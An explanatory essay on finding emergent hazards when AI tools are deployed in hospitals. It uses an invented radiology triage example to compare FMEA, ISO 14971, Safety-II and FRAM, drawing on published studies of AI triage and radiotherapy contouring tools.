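# Finding AI deployment hazards that arise without any component failure

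## How a system can cause harm when every part works

System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how a system might hurt people and how to prevent it. Its basic term is *hazard*, which means a state of a system that can lead to harm when conditions are unfavourable. A nuclear plant that has released radioactive material is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the material away from the nearest town and nobody there falls ill. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses this example to explain that engineers work on hazards rather than directly on harm because they can do something about the release but can't control the weather.

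Many hazards start with a *component failure*, in which a device, program or person does not do what its specification requires. For example, a valve sticks or a nurse skips a required check. An *emergent hazard* comes from the way parts interact. It needs no component failure, and examining any one part alone does not reveal it. *An STPA Primer* (2013) illustrates emergence with gridlock. You can't tell whether a car will end up in gridlock by inspecting that car, because it depends on the other cars, the distances between them and the layout of the roads.

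Leveson and Thomas also describe a more everyday case from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks, even though the device and the ferries had all worked correctly.

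AI tools are nearly always used within a *sociotechnical system*, which means technology together with the people, rules and organisation around it. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, describe such systems as complex interactions between operators, teams, technology, the organisation and their surroundings. When a new AI tool is added, people adjust to it, often in ways its developers never considered.

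### Reliability and safety

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. An engineer can measure a part's reliability by testing it on its own against its specification, but can learn little about safety that way because safety is a property of the whole system.

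Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the spacecraft's legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs during the descent produced false signals in the same sensors. This noise was normal and expected, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, and its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. So the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground, even though both the legs and the software met their requirements.

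Unreliable behavior can also keep a system safe. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable by definition, yet Leveson points to many cases in which operators prevented an accident by ignoring it. By contrast, at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, the operators contributed to the accident by following the instructions from their training.

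Whether a component failed on the Mars Polar Lander depends partly on definitions. A sceptic can say that the engineers who wrote the requirements failed, and if "component" includes every designer and manager, and "failure" includes every omission, then every accident involves a component failure. Leveson's narrower usage has a practical point, though. The landing software will pass any amount of testing against its requirements, because the omission is in the requirements themselves.

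The sceptic has a stronger argument about how often accidents happen without any component failure. Leveson also discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. In her account, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the loading and the timetable each made sensible decisions given what they knew, but none of them knew how their decisions affected the others. However, the crewman who was supposed to close the bow doors was asleep in his cabin, which is a component failure by any definition. In *An STPA Primer*, Leveson acknowledges that her example accidents often involved component failures as well as other causes. A method that could find only emergent hazards would therefore be of limited use.

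### An invented example: the scan list

In this invented example, a hospital buys an AI tool that flags incoming scans that look urgent, so that radiologists can read those first. According to its specification, the tool has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the urgent scans) and a specificity of 90% (it leaves 90% of the others unflagged). Of every 1,000 scans, 20 are urgent. The tool flags 18 of these and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 scans that are not urgent, for a total of 116 flagged scans and 884 unflagged ones.

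Before the tool was introduced, the radiologists read scans in order of arrival, and scans waited 4 hours on average, or 4,000 hours in total for 1,000 scans. The tool changes the order of the queue but does not make anyone read faster, so the total wait stays the same if all scans take about equally long to read. The 116 flagged scans now wait 1 hour each, which leaves 3,884 hours of waiting for the 884 unflagged scans, or about 4.4 hours each. Nearly all hospitals would accept making most patients wait about 24 minutes longer so that 18 urgent patients can have their scans read three hours sooner.

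Then the staff learn something about their new tool. Of the 884 scans that it leaves unflagged, 882 turn out not to be urgent, so a radiologist working through that pile meets an urgent scan about once in 442. Other work is pressing. The department moves unflagged scans to a next-day list, where they wait 24 hours. (This figure no longer follows from the arithmetic of the queue. The staff have chosen the delay, and they spend the hours it frees on something else.)

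| Scans | Number | Wait before the tool | Wait with the tool | Wait with the next-day list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent, flagged | 18 | 4 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Urgent, missed | 2 | 4 h | 4.4 h | 24 h |
| Not urgent, flagged | 98 | 4 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Not urgent, unflagged | 882 | 4 h | 4.4 h | 24 h |

The two missed patients now wait six times as long as they would have before the hospital had any AI. The hazard is an urgent scan on a list that nobody will open until the next day. Harm follows if, for example, one of the patients has a brain bleed that grows overnight. Yet the tool still meets its specification, and the staff made a reasonable decision on the evidence they had.

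Under the US regulation on triage software of this type, which FindLaw reproduces, the device does not remove cases from a reading queue, and standard care remains the default for every case. The invented tool complies because it only flags scans. The staff moved the rest to the next-day list, so one might argue that they misused the tool. If the hospital had a rule that someone must read every scan on the day it arrives, the list would have broken it, and an investigator could have recorded a component failure. The hospital had no such rule because, until the tool arrived, nobody had a reason to sort the queue into scans that could wait and scans that could not.

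The tool is realistic enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 AI triage devices. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, by FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), averages the accuracy of 24 of them. The twelve that look for blocked brain arteries had a mean sensitivity of 92% and a mean specificity of 91%, and the twelve that look for bleeding in the skull averaged 94% and 93%. Flagged patients can also benefit greatly. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

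Mastrianni and colleagues also simulated what happens to the other patients in the queue. In one scenario, one tool looks for blocked arteries and another looks for one kind of bleed, but no tool looks for subarachnoid haemorrhage, another dangerous kind. Patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage wait considerably longer than they would without any AI, because other patients keep moving ahead of them. As the bleed tool's false-alarm rate rises, it flags more of these patients by mistake, and eventually they wait less than they would without any AI. The tool's accuracy figures wouldn't reveal that these patients benefit when it gets worse at its own task.

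The researchers have no clinical data to confirm the version of their model with several diseases, although an earlier version, with one tool and one disease, was consistent with real data. Their simulated radiologists also never change their habits, and always read the unflagged scans in order as soon as they finish the flagged ones. The next-day list is a made-up example, added to show what can happen when people do change their habits.

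### What an accuracy test would have shown

To test the tool's accuracy, an evaluator would run it on 1,000 scans that experts had already classified. The tool would flag 18 of the 20 urgent scans and leave 882 of the other 980 unflagged, which would be good enough to pass. If the evaluator repeated the test after the department introduced the next-day list, the results would be the same, because the tool itself would not have changed.

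The test reveals the two misses, and a careful reader of the results would ask about them. But it doesn't measure the harm a miss causes, which depends on how long the department leaves unflagged scans waiting. A more accurate tool might not remove the hazard either. With a sensitivity of 95%, the tool would miss one urgent scan instead of two. Only one of the 883 unflagged scans would then be urgent, so leaving them until the next day would seem more justified than before.

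Regulators nonetheless rely chiefly on accuracy for these tools. On its classification page for one type of triage software, the FDA treats high sensitivity and specificity as establishing effective triage. The rule in the Federal Register (2020) also requires manufacturers to describe how the algorithm affects clinical practice or patient care. But a manufacturer could write that description in good faith and leave out the next-day list, because the staff had not yet thought of it.

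Measuring waiting times seems the obvious improvement, and it helps less than one would expect. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, proposed a measure for exactly this purpose, the change in the average wait of patients who have the disease. They calculate the average wait with the tool as

W = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

where Se is the sensitivity, W₊ the average wait of flagged scans and W₋ that of unflagged ones. For the invented hospital, before the next-day list, this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4.4, or about 1.3 hours. With the next-day list it gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 24, which is 3.3 hours. Both are below the original 4 hours. By this measure the tool still saves the average urgent patient some 40 minutes, while two of the twenty wait a full day. Someone who compared 1.3 with 3.3 would notice that a good deal of the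 benefit had gone. Someone who compared only "before the tool" with "now" would report a success.

Thompson and colleagues also found that triage tools save the most time in busy, short-staffed clinics, which is presumably where a next-day list is most tempting.

To see the hazard in the data, the hospital would have to track the missed patients separately, which is hard because nobody knows who they are until someone has read their scans. The hospital could still limit the harm without identifying them. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a simulation study of a hospital's X-ray queue, proposes moving any scan that has waited longer than a set maximum to the front of the list. With a maximum of six hours, for example, the two patients would never have waited overnight. The tool's accuracy would stay the same, since the cap changes only the queue.

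Published studies seldom examine this level. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) charted 275 publications on AI in health care from 2017 to April 2026 and found measures of workflow or process in only 13 of them (4.7%). The selection favoured reviews and studies of prospective evaluation, implementation or cost, so workflow measures should be more common in it than in the field at large. The count suggests that if hazards like the next-day list were common, few of these publications would have detected them, though it does not show that they are common.

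### Four ways to look for such hazards

Safety specialists and AI evaluators have four broad approaches that might have found this hazard before two patients spent a night waiting. The traditional one is to list what can fail. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), for example, a team works out how each part or step can fail and with what effect, then ranks the results. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel prefers to study how ordinary work varies from day to day, and his Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) models how those variations combine. In Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from how the system is controlled and work out when each command or decision would be unsafe. The fourth approach is to measure, by testing the model, running trials and monitoring what happens in use.

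These approaches can be combined. Slater (2025), in *The Full Set*, argues for combining STPA and FRAM because STPA is good at reasoning about control and FRAM at showing how people adapt. Bracco and Ivaldi likewise doubt that any single model of accidents suits every system. But the four approaches differ on where knowledge about interactions comes from. Their advocates disagree about whether anyone could have worked out the next-day list in advance and, if so, whether by studying the parts, the daily work or the structure of control.

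## The case for listing failures: FMEA

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is older than FRAM and STPA, and hospital staff are more likely to have met it. Histories of the method usually begin with a US military procedure from 1949. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) traces the wider practice of analysing hazards in advance to the early 1960s at the latest, when the US Department of Defense used it to assess the reliability of its systems. FMEA still reflects that origin, as analysts start from a system's parts and work upwards.

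Radiotherapy adopted the method after 2003, when the American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up a task group on it. About three quarters of the 62 radiotherapy hazard analyses that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed used FMEA. Software now outlines organs and plans radiation doses in radiotherapy, so the field is also a good place to look for FMEAs of AI.

### From a list to a number

A team first divides a system into parts, or a process into steps. For each one, the members list the *failure modes*, which are the ways it can go wrong, and trace the effects and causes of each. They then give every failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates how bad the effect is and occurrence (O) how often the failure happens. Detection (D) rates how likely the failure is to slip through before it does harm, so a 10 means that almost nobody would notice. Multiplying the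 scores gives the *risk priority number*:

RPN = S × O × D

The team picks a cut-off score, finds a remedy for each failure mode above it, and scores those failure modes again once the remedy is in place. Sometimes the team instead predicts the new scores before making the changes. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* (2025), a review of 18 studies in children's hospital care, found four that recalculated the scores after making changes and one that recalculated them by assuming the changes had been made.

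AI makes the first step harder. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an analyst can split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but can't split a neural network in the same way. Hospital teams get around this by dividing the work into steps without dividing the model. "The tool classifies the scan" is then a single step, and the team only has to ask how that step can go wrong.

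The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a version of FMEA for healthcare, called HFMEA. *Challenging cases in infection prevention and control* (2025) describes its main change, replacing the risk priority number with a hazard scoring matrix. The team rates severity and probability from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. If the result is 8 or more, or if this one failure could make the whole process fail, the team asks whether an effective control already exists and whether the failure is so obvious that someone would catch it anyway. If neither is true, the team has to act.

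### An FMEA of the scan list

Suppose the hospital in the invented example carries out an FMEA before switching on its triage tool. The scores below are also invented. The last column shows what the same team would calculate after the department starts moving unflagged scans to a next-day list.

| Failure mode | Effect at first | S | O | D | RPN at first | RPN with the next-day list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
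| Tool leaves an urgent scan unflagged | The scan waits 4.4 hours | 3 | 5 | 8 | 120 | 9 × 5 × 8 = 360 |
| Tool flags a scan that is not urgent | Other scans wait slightly longer | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Tool goes offline and flags nothing | Radiologists read scans in order of arrival | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 | 9 × 4 × 5 = 180 |
| Scan arrives under another patient's name | Doctors treat the wrong patient | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |

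The unflagged urgent scan ranks highest, mainly because nobody can tell it from the other unflagged scans without reading it. Strictly speaking, the row does not belong in a table of failures, because the tool's specification allows for some misses. Few teams would leave it out for that reason, but any that did would lose the most important row.

At first the row has a severity of only 3, because a missed patient waits 24 minutes longer than before the hospital had the tool. With the next-day list, that patient waits a full day and the severity rises to 9. The tool still misses the same scans at the same rate, and they are just as hard to spot. The team has no new failure mode to add, because only the consequence of the failure has changed. (Under HFMEA, the row might go from 1 × 4 = 4, which the team could drop, to 4 × 4 = 16, the highest possible score.) An outage also becomes much more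 serious. It used to return the department to reading scans in order, but now it sends every urgent scan to the next-day list unless someone notices that the flags are missing.

A team that repeated the FMEA at this point would very probably find the hazard. The row is already there, and the team would only have to ask how long an unflagged scan now waits. But the department sees the next-day list as a scheduling decision that has little to do with the AI tool, so nobody has a reason to repeat the analysis.

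Some teams score the worst credible effect instead of the expected one. Since a brain bleed can kill within 4.4 hours, they would give the missed scan a 9 from the start and presumably act on it before anyone was harmed. But the next-day list would not change their table, so the table would not show that the danger had grown.

The choice of remedy matters too. A cap on waiting times would have protected the two missed patients by lowering the severity of a miss. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that teams usually try to lower occurrence or improve detection instead. Here that would mean buying a more accurate tool or having someone check the unflagged scans, the work the department was trying to put off.

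### What the priority number means

Three rows in the table have a risk priority number of 40, but they are probably not equally risky, since in one of them doctors end up treating the wrong patient.

FMEA scores are ranks, so their product has no fixed meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Multiplication would make sense if the scores were quantities. The number of failures per year, times the share that go undetected, times the harm each of those does, gives the expected harm per year.

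For example, the misfiled scan (10 × 2 × 2) and the outage as originally scored (2 × 4 × 5) both come to 40. On a scale of ranks, only the order of the labels matters, so a team may change the labels as long as it keeps them in order. If it changes every 2 to a 3 and every 3 to a 3.5, the misfiled scan scores 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 and the outage 3 × 4 × 5 = 60. If it changes every 2 to a 1.5 instead, the misfiled scan scores 22.5 and the outage 30. Which problem ranks as more urgent therefore depends on the choice of labels, even though nothing about the hospital has changed.

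Ties are common because three scores from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different products. In *Utilizing process mining in quality management* (2025), a radiotherapy clinic published an FMEA of its AI contouring software, which outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a scan. Seven of the eleven failure modes have the same product, 24, including over-reliance on the AI and errors in passing data between programs. The most severe failure, a system breakdown, ranks second from the bottom with a product of 10.

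The same problem affects cut-offs. The most common cut-off in the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues was an RPN above 100, followed by one above 125. The missed scan starts at 120, so a hospital using the first cut-off would have to act on it, but one using the second would not. Hindmarsh and colleagues also warn against comparing RPNs between sites, because teams define their scales differently and work under different conditions.

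Practitioners know about this weakness and have partly worked around it. Sixteen of the reviewed studies added a separate cut-off for severity, so that a rare but terrible failure would not be overlooked because of its low RPN. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with a table of priorities. Many of the radiotherapy studies describe the ranking as a rough way to compare failure modes, which is a reasonable defence if the team treats it as rough.

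### What the list is good for

A defender of FMEA can accept the whole argument against its arithmetic and still argue for keeping the list of failures. The list is easy to audit because an inspector can pick any row and ask what the hospital did about it. Hospitals and inspectors also know the format. According to *Applying healthcare failure mode and effect analysis to enhance patient-controlled analgesia*, the main US hospital accreditor wants hospitals to analyse high-risk processes in advance at least once a year.

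FMEA needs no patients, trial or working product, but it does take staff time. At the University Hospital of Würzburg, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, spent about 100 staff hours on meetings and scoring to update the FMEA of one AI-driven treatment machine, and they estimate that preparation took as long again. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (2026) lists time, staffing and expertise among the reasons clinics make limited use of such methods.

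The defender's most important claim is that a failure mode does not have to be a malfunction, so an FMEA can have a row for correct output that is used wrongly. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) has analysts go through each exchange between a person and an AI system and ask whether the person means to use the output as the designer intended. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise includes unclear escalation paths and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, in its FMEA for AI.

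With a prompt like that, the hospital's team might have written "staff treat an unflagged scan as a scan that can wait", which describes the next-day list before it exists. The FMEA format can therefore record an emergent hazard, but the team has to think of the hazard first. The basic procedure gives little help with that, because it directs attention to one step at a time and the next-day list comes from several circumstances at once. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) also warns that AI researchers have adopted FMEA and other safety techniques without the practical knowledge of where in a system's life each one belongs, and have misjudged what the results can show.

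### ISO 14971 and hazards in normal use

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify a device's foreseeable hazards in both normal and fault conditions. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses they did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

Both parts of the rule are relevant to the scan list. The two missed scans are a hazard in normal conditions. The next-day list is arguably foreseeable misuse, though a manufacturer could reply that nobody foresaw it.

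FMEA alone does not satisfy ISO 14971. An X-ray machine exposes patients to radiation even when it works perfectly, and a team that lists only failures will leave that hazard out. Counting normal use and misuse as "failure modes" helps, but the analysis then covers only the cases the team remembers to include. The standard also defines risk by the probability and severity of *harm*, whereas an FMEA team usually scores how often the *failure* occurs. When the hospital starts its next-day list, misses are as frequent as before, but each one is more likely to injure somebody. Manufacturers can still use FMEA for fault conditions if they look for the remaining hazards another way.

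The standard is also written for manufacturers, but the hospital created the next-day list. British rules require both the manufacturer of a digital health product and the organisation that operates it to justify its safe use, as *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis, 2022) explains. The paper's table of AI hazards borrows its terms from ISO 14971. Two of its four entries concern how people use a product, with causes such as inadequate supervision and poor documentation of where the product fits into a patient's care. The table gives no likelihoods, so a hospital can use it to look for hazards but not to decide which to fix first.

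### What FMEAs of AI tools have found

The most informative recent example concerns the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center that automatically contours CT scans and designs radiation treatments. Earlier teams had carried out two FMEAs of it, and the larger one listed 290 failure modes. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of these concerned the steps in which people edit, review and upload the contours.

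Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, looked for anything the earlier teams had missed. Their group of medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers asked four language models for suggestions and received 190. After removing duplicates, irrelevant items and failures already on record, they had 79 new failure modes, which they scored themselves. Three exceeded the cut-off of 125:

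| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality check bypassed, because users assume the system has done it | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Responsibility silently deferred to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| No one designated to validate contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

The software does not malfunction in any of these. The team attributed 40 of the 79 failure modes to software errors and 19 to operator errors. Only two of the ten highest-scoring failure modes are software problems, and the team attributed the other eight to operator error or off-label use. Some of those eight are ordinary mistakes, such as importing an old draft of a plan, so the number of interaction hazards in the top ten ranges from three on a cautious count to eight on a generous one.

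"No one designated to validate contours" is close to a pure emergent hazard. The team attributed it to operator error, but the operators are all doing their assigned jobs, and none of those jobs includes validating contours. The team found the hazard using FMEA even though FMEA's categories had no good place for it.

It is less certain how real these risks are. Nair and colleagues showed the ten items to two groups of users in South Africa, who found the top three plausible but said their clinics already assigned the checks to particular staff. Most of the failures had never come up in their work. The larger of the earlier FMEAs had also listed missing quality checks, with over-trust in the software as the cause. Nair and colleagues count their version as new because its cause is confusion about roles, but a sceptic might call it a refinement of the earlier one.

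Other teams have stayed closer to the software. In the clinic's table of eleven failure modes for AI contouring, two are clearly about what people do, namely relying too much on the AI and selecting the wrong images. For language models, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted a variant of FMEA to hospital discharge summaries. A panel of eight experts drew up 14 failure modes, and reviewers used them to assess 36 summaries that an open model had written from the records of four patients in Geneva. The reviewers were judging finished texts, so an analysis of this kind can find dangerous errors in a summary but would not reveal, for example, that doctors had stopped opening the full record because the summaries were usually good.

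Detection scores are especially doubtful because they often assume that a human reviewer will catch the error. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested this assumption on a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant. They produced 20 prostate cancer plans and deliberately entered a wrong dose or a wrong safety margin in five. The software then planned each treatment correctly for the values it had received. Five physicists reviewed the plans and caught 80% of the wrong doses. Two never commented on the margins and missed every wrong one. The other three caught all the wrong margins but also objected to many correct ones. The best of these three passed 63% of the correct margins and the worst only 13%. The test was small and limited to one institution, but it is hard to see what single detection score a team could have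 given that review.

Unusually, the Würzburg study makes it possible to compare an FMEA with the problems that later occurred. The hospital's machine uses AI to redraw the contours and adapt the treatment plan at each session. Before the first patient, the team had listed 122 failure modes. During the first year, staff recorded 126 irregularities, 66 of them in adaptive treatments, and caught most of them in routine checks. The team had foreseen many of the irregularities, which is better evidence for FMEA than a long list of plausible failure modes.

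After a year of use, the revised list included new risks. The top-ranked risk was that a doctor who knows the patient is unexpectedly away, and the stand-in knows the machine but not the reasoning behind that patient's contours. The second and sixth risks came from steps the hospital had added to the workflow. Staff had to enter treatment sessions by hand in a second record system, and if they forgot one or entered one that had not taken place, a patient could receive the wrong number of sessions. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that teams across the field likewise mostly respond to an FMEA by adding checks and procedures, and few redesign the process to remove the source of the problem.

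Wegener and colleagues also describe unforeseen irregularities. In one, a patient's target area only just fitted within the machine's treatment field in the original plan. On a later day, the patient lay slightly differently or the anatomy had changed, and the area no longer fitted. The machine could not add a second field that was not in the original plan, so the adapted plan was unusable. The original plan had been sound, the patient had moved no more than usual, and the machine had worked as designed.

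## The case for studying everyday variability: Safety-II and FRAM

Erik Hollnagel argues that safety work should start with *performance variability*, the ordinary differences in when and how well people and systems do a task as they adapt to conditions. Lists of failures seldom include ordinary variation, such as day-to-day differences in how the Würzburg patient lay, because nothing has failed.

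### Why ordinary work matters

The argument begins with the observation that instructions are never complete, and that nobody could follow all of them anyway. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) notes that some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies formally in force, and that a hospital would stop functioning if its staff constantly consulted them all. So people fill the gaps with judgement. They rarely have enough time or information to do this perfectly, so their adjustments are approximate.

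*The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an emergency department whose written procedures assume it has enough capacity for the patients who arrive. When it doesn't, the doctors order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, and decide who can wait. This usually works, but occasionally they delay a patient who needed to be seen sooner. On Hollnagel's view, the doctors did the same thing in both cases, and only the outcome distinguishes the good decision from the bad one.

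If that is right, studying only accidents means looking at a small and unrepresentative sample. When a procedure goes wrong once in 10,000 times, the other 9,999 cases show how people normally make it work, and safety departments mostly ignore them. Hollnagel and colleagues call the usual approach *Safety-I*. It defines safety as few things going wrong, and its method is to find and remove the causes of failures. *Safety-II* defines safety as many things going right, and its method is to understand and support the adjustments that people make. Safety-I managers tend to see human variability as a threat, while Safety-II managers worry that removing it would also remove the successes.

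The next-day list illustrates this argument. Staff postpone every unflagged scan on the same evidence, and the decision is harmless in 882 cases out of 884. An investigator who looked only at the two bad cases would probably record an error of judgement, and would then have trouble explaining why the same judgement caused no problems in the others.

It fits other accidents less well. The crewman who slept while the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its doors open was not making a sensible adjustment that usually works. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that most adverse events are simple enough for the familiar methods and describe Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. (Leveson objects that Safety-I is a straw man.) The case for Safety-II therefore depends on how many accidents are like the next-day list, and nobody has a good count.

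Safety-II also distinguishes *work-as-imagined*, the job as procedures, managers and designers describe it, from *work-as-done*, the job as people carry it out. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), an interview for an American patient-safety website, Hollnagel says that people know how they do their own work but imagine how others do theirs. He describes Danish health managers who bought an expensive computer system, expecting doctors to dictate their own notes, and dismissed nearly all the secretaries. About two years later, the managers had to rehire many of them.

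Hospital staff sometimes keep patients safe through work that their managers don't imagine them doing. Verhagen and colleagues mention a hospital secretary who, though it was not formally part of the job, kept a personal checklist for patients taking blood thinners before surgery and phoned the doctors whenever a plan looked unusual. If a hospital replaced that secretary with software built from the job description, it would lose this check without knowing the check had existed.

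### The four principles of FRAM

FRAM is a method for modelling work based on this view. Two of its four principles are the claims above: the *equivalence of success and failure* (both come from the same kind of process) and *approximate adjustments*.

The third principle is *emergence*. According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a summary on the method's website, the normal variability of one activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even to count as a malfunction. But the variability of several activities can combine to produce an outcome out of proportion to any one of them.

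The last principle, *functional resonance*, describes how this happens. In physics, small pushes can send a swing very high if they come at the right moments. Similarly, several ordinary adjustments can coincide and reinforce one another. The analogy is loose, since a hospital has no natural frequency and nobody can calculate when adjustments will coincide. In practice, it means that an analyst should look both for variations that amplify one another and for variations that absorb one another. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sums up the question as whether normal variability could produce a bad outcome even if the controls work as designed.

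### Functions and their six aspects

A FRAM model consists of *functions*, the activities needed to get something done. The analyst writes each function as a verb phrase, such as "read the scans". People and machines are not functions, but the analyst notes who or what carries out each one.

Each function has up to six *aspects*. *Participatory design of an improvement intervention* (McNab, Freestone and colleagues, 2018) illustrates them with a clinical assessment. The example comes from the paper's model of how community health services in one part of Scotland deal with possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The last column applies the same aspects to the invented hospital.

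| Aspect | Meaning | Assess a patient | Read the scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | Patient arrives at the consulting room | Ordered list of scans |
| Output | What the function produces | Completed assessment | Reports |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | Appointment booked | Scans filed under the right names |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | Thermometer, stethoscope | Radiologists on duty |
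| Control | What guides or regulates it | Protocol or guidelines | Reporting standards |
| Time | Time limits that affect it | 10-minute consultation | End of the shift |

The functions connect through these aspects. "Appointment booked", for example, is the output of one function and a precondition of another, so the two are *coupled*. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018), a short guide for practitioners, requires every aspect of the functions under study to come from somewhere and every output to go somewhere. To stop the model from growing forever, the analyst can put *background functions* at its edges and assume they stay constant.

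This bookkeeping finds real gaps. *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) applied it to draft guidelines for two intensive care units. The Australian draft rated the unit green, amber or red according to how full it was, partly so that surgeons could book extra operations when there was room. The draft seemed ready to use, but when the researchers modelled it as 22 functions, they found that many outputs were not used by any other function and that there was no step for releasing spare beds when the unit was green. The staff then added steps to tell the surgeons about spare capacity.

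The Danish draft, on moving patients from intensive care to a ward, required a meeting at short notice between a doctor and a nurse from each department. The model showed how many later steps depended on that meeting. The clinicians concluded that the meeting was unrealistic and decided to look for another solution. In both hospitals, the team found the problems before the guideline came into use. Most of these problems were gaps in a procedure, though, which are easier to find than hazards in a procedure without gaps.

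### A FRAM of the scan list

A FRAM analysis has four steps. In the first, the team identifies the functions by watching the work and interviewing the people who do it. Hollnagel suggests asking about routine work rather than accidents. His sample questions cover how people know when to start, what they do if information is missing, and what happens if staffing is short.

Suppose the invented hospital does this soon after switching on its triage tool, early enough to see how the next-day list begins. The team settles on six functions.

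| Function | Carried out by | Where the output goes | Ordinary variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the scans | Radiographers | Scans are an input to flagging and to ordering the list | Background, assumed constant |
| Flag the scans | AI tool | Flags are a control on ordering the list | Misses 2 of 20 urgent scans |
| Staff the reading room | Manager | Radiologists are a resource for reading, and their number is a control on ordering the list | One radiologist short on about one day in five |
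| Order the list | Coordinator | The list is an input to reading | On short-staffed days, unflagged scans move to the next day |
| Read the scans | Radiologists | Reports are an input to treatment, and experience of the unflagged scans is a control on ordering the list | Faster or slower from day to day |
| Treat the patients | Ward doctors | Outside the model | Background, assumed constant |

In the second step, the team describes how each output varies. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. In Hollnagel's guide, an output is precise if it meets the needs of the function that uses it next. The tool's flags are good enough for deciding what to read first, because a patient whose scan the tool misses waits only 24 minutes longer than before. When the coordinator starts using the flags to decide which scans can wait until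 tomorrow, they become much too imprecise, even though their sensitivity is still 90%.

The guide also assumes by default that people vary often and widely, that organisations vary slowly but widely, and that technology hardly varies unless there is reason to think otherwise. An analyst has to override the technology default for an AI tool. Otherwise, the team would treat the flags as constant and the model would leave out the missed scans.

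The third step traces how variation in one function affects the next. Before the hospital had the tool, when a radiologist was absent, the queue grew and somebody stayed late to clear it, because any of the unread scans might have been urgent. This absorbed most of the variation in staffing, so the average wait rose only from 4 hours to, say, 5.

With the tool, all the scans left over at the end of a short-staffed day are unflagged. Only about one in 442 of them is urgent, so staying late to read them seems excessive. The coordinator moves them to the next day and everybody goes home. The waiting times for an urgent scan are now as follows.

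| | Fully staffed day | Short-staffed day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the tool | 4 h | 5 h |
| Tool flags the scan | 1 h | 1 h |
| Tool misses the scan | 4.4 h | 24 h |

Compared with a normal day before the tool, the staff shortage alone delays an urgent patient by an hour, a missed flag alone by 24 minutes, and the two together by 20 hours. The extra delay comes from how the coordinator orders the list. If somebody still stayed late, the patient in the bottom right-hand corner would wait perhaps five and a half hours. Staying late used to protect patients, but the tool has removed the reason for it, and nobody notices that the habit has gone because no procedure mentioned it.

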